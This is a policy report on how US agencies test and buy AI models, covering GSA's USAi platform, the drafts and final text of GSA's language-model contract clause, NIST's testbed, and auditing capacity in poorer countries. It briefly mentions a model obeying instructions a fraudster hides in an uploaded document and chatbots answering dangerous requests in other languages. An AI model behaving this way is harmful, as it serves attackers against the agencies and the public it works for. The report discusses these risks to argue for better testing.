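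USAi began as a free service, but GSA plans to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. Fees could pay for updates, but they could also lead an agency with a tight budget to skip testing. Several AI companies had offered the government a year's access to their products for $1, so even a small testing fee could exceed the price of the product.

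Much of this testing measures a model's performance at its job, while safety tests check whether it could cause harm. A model might process 98% of benefit claims correctly (an invented figure) and still follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an uploaded document. An agency that tests only ordinary claims will probably never discover this problem. The two kinds of test overlap, since a wrong answer about medicine is both a performance failure and a danger to the patient.

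NIST's newest testing programme is also about performance. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, announced in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on data that NIST keeps secret. The first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good score on the public safety task might show that a model reads emergency images well, but not that it resists tampering. NIST could use the same secret-data method for safety tests, and CAISI's private coding test already works similarly.

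### A right to test, written into the contract

An agency that buys a model may need the supplier's permission and help to test it. GSA has tried to secure both through a standard contract clause for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It published a first draft in March 2026, a second in June and the final text on 28 September. The final text took effect on 19 October, 227 days after the first draft.

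The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) set out the government's right to run automated tests on the working system at any time, using its own questions. It required the contractor to provide the tools for testing and let the government keep the questions secret. These terms would stop a supplier from submitting a specially prepared version or training its model on the test.

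According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause still lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, though other parts of the clause changed a great deal.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
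| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must use American-run systems as much as possible |
| Political neutrality | No favouring of "ideological dogmas" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the order |

In June, GSA also narrowed the government's licence to cover only the work described in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March draft had, worryingly, let the government use the system for any lawful purpose. In March, GSA had also wanted to stop systems from refusing requests because of a company's own policies. Some of those policies exist to prevent harm, so an agency could have gained the right to test a model's safeguards while forbidding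 the supplier to apply them.

The final clause gives the government a right to test but, as far as its published terms show, no duty or money to do so. An agency gains very little from that right if it has nobody who can write or run a test. The clause may still influence suppliers, since they can't know which agencies will test them.

#### Objections to the clause

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major concerns about the earlier drafts, including that the June draft might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said that prime contractors couldn't realistically pass the clause's duties on to the developers of open-weight models. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the company that later sells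 it to the government.

GSA partly accepted this argument. Contractors don't have to impose the rules about foreign control on developers of fully open models, which are released with their training data and code as well as their weights. The exemption doesn't cover models released with only their weights, which include many of the best downloadable models.

Civil liberties groups worry more about political tests. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose models give answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for such rejections than earlier ones did.

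The objection matters for safety as well as free speech. If suppliers see government testing as a political exercise, they have a reason to dispute every result, including a finding that a model leaks private data. GSA could reduce that risk by publishing its definitions and methods while keeping the questions secret. The June draft already moved towards this by requiring officials to explain the basis for a finding of bias and give the supplier a chance to fix the problem before ending the contract.

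### Has a test result decided a purchase?

There seems to be no public example of a federal AI purchase decided by a safety test. In October 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) planned to give Anthropic a six-month contract without competition, because its $1 deal with the company was about to expire. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* reports that the department justified the award by the need for continuity, and mentions no test result. Two procurement lawyers doubted the justification. HHS had stopped using Anthropic's products earlier in the year, after President Trump banned them across the government, and had used other models instead. The ban, which a judge has since blocked, followed a dispute with the Pentagon, not a failed test.

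GSA has promoted its government-wide deals mainly on price. Anthropic's new agreement gives agencies a 40% discount and OpenAI's gives 50%, according to Executive Gov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). When several companies charged $1, agencies couldn't choose between them on price, so test results could have been an obvious alternative. Agencies may have used USAi this way without saying so. But a supplier that never sees a rival win because of a better safety result has little commercial reason to improve its own.

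In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Defense Department officials to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release, and to treat meeting that target as a main criterion when buying models. He also asked for benchmarks of models' "objectivity". A month earlier, Congress had told the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027.

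One proposal, continuous benchmarking, could fit testing into those 30 days. The department would keep a set of tests based on its own missions and run them automatically on every new version of a model. Buyers could then use the latest scores when they place or renew an order. This would be much faster than designing a new trial each time, and it would show when an update makes a model worse.

Its value for safety depends on which tests the department includes. A model that identifies vehicles in images could improve its average score while becoming easier to fool with a painted pattern, and buyers who look only at that score would miss the new weakness. Setting a separate minimum for each important safety test would prevent this, but the department would need to update the tests as suppliers learn to pass them.

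### When the same agency promotes and tests AI

GSA has conflicting incentives. It says its partnership with CAISI is meant to help agencies adopt AI faster, more securely and with greater confidence. It has also worked with companies to shorten purchasing times and speed up security approval, and it reports that its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.6 billion. It hasn't published a comparable figure for harms prevented or models rejected. Officials who are judged on adoption and savings will find it hard to welcome a test that delays a popular product.

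Keeping the two jobs close together has advantages. Agencies come to USAi because they want to use AI, and a separate testing office might not hear about a purchase until it was too late. GSA also sees how staff use the models, which helps it write realistic tests. Slow approval is risky too, because employees may use unapproved chatbots on their own phones while they wait.

GSA could keep running the platform while someone without adoption targets decides whether a model has passed its safety tests. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to a department whose job is to promote growth, and the White House has already limited what CAISI publishes. Each agency's inspector general could instead check a sample of approvals. GSA could also publish how many models it tested, how many failed and how many agencies bought the failed models anyway.

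Agencies can move quickly with less risk by starting small. If a hypothetical office that handles 10,000 cases a day gives a new model 1% of them for two weeks, the model affects 1,400 cases instead of 140,000. The right to suspend a model at any time also makes early use safer, provided the agency can work without it. HHS's experience suggests that a second supplier makes this possible.

### Governments with few testers

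In much of the world, there are hardly any evaluators to hire. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by comparison, had 524 companies offering some form of AI assurance in 2024.

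Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main problem is a lack of funding, rather than the usual explanation of a lack of experts, because experts appear when someone requires their work and pays for it. Brazil's national AI plan is worth about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5%, about $21 million, is for oversight. No major funder of important AI systems in these regions requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

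Some evidence supports auditing AI systems. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit of Robot Laura, which predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will get worse. The auditors found that it was more likely to underestimate the danger to younger women and recommended adjusting it. Eticas also assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with money from Germany's development agency, and found problems worth fixing in every one. A research group at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile has assessed more than a dozen public systems since 2021, so local expertise can grow where researchers have regular work and access.

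Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of algorithm auditors, so both would gain from compulsory evaluation. Their evidence doesn't include a country where a local industry developed after evaluation became compulsory. Money may help less with testing frontier models, which requires scarce specialists and early access. Smaller governments may do better to use UK AISI's results for frontier models and spend their own money testing the systems they buy.

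Governments can't rely on foreign test results for everything. Audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test data. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them when they are made in another language.

Procurement could create the missing demand. The teams behind the 13 assessed systems gained no advantage in public tenders by fixing the systems' faults. A ministry could give extra points to bidders who pass an independent evaluation, or set aside 2% of each AI contract to pay for one. On $20 million of contracts a year, that would be $400,000. Without further conditions, much of this money might go to foreign companies, so the ministry could require them to work with a local university and leave the test data and software there. Later evaluations would cost less because the local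 team would only have to run an existing method.

The contract also needs to guarantee access and publication. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical experts to examine the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives. The experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. Their findings mattered because a court had the power to act on them, and it declared the system unconstitutional.

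### What the contract should cover after delivery

AI systems and the tools for testing them need attention after delivery. A good contract would cover at least the following.

| Subject | Contract for an AI system | Contract for a testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Notice before planned changes | A yearly price for repairs and new questions |
| Retesting | Old and new versions available side by side | The tool must work with new models |
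| Incidents | Reports of harm as well as security breaches | New tests based on real incidents |
| Training | Staff learn when to overrule or stop the system | Staff learn to run the tool and explain its results |

Officials should compare the cost of updates before they choose a supplier. Suppose one tool costs £1 million to buy and £300,000 a year to maintain, while another costs £1.3 million and £100,000 a year. After four years, the first has cost £2.2 million and the second £1.7 million. Neither tool will stay useful for long if the department has budgeted only for the purchase.

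GSA's clause for AI systems gives contractors seven days to report any change that significantly weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, so the report may arrive after the change. A contractor that sells someone else's model may not know about the change. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that such contractors may depend on the model's developer for news of changes and incidents. Agencies should therefore rerun their own tests regularly, even when nobody has reported a change.

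For planned replacements, the March draft required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a new major version, or 15 days with a minor one, before withdrawing the old version. An agency could use that time to test both versions on the same work, with enough cases to tell a real decline from chance. If the old version gets 95% right and the new one 90%, an agency needs about 430 separate cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same cases on both versions may reduce that number.

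GSA's final clause requires contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and send daily updates until they resolve the problem, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The duty covers incidents that may affect government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice without a data breach, the contractor might not have to report it. Agencies should require reports of such cases in their contracts. The clause also requires systems to provide a summary of their recorded steps, which would help investigators work out what an AI agent did before it caused harm.

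Training should include practice on real results. An agency could give its staff two versions of a model, one with a deliberate fault, and see whether they can find the fault and explain it to a manager. The people who pass should have written authority to suspend the system, or at least direct access to someone who has it. The contract for the testing tool should also specify when to retire the tool. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the agency should stop paying for the old questions and order harder ones.
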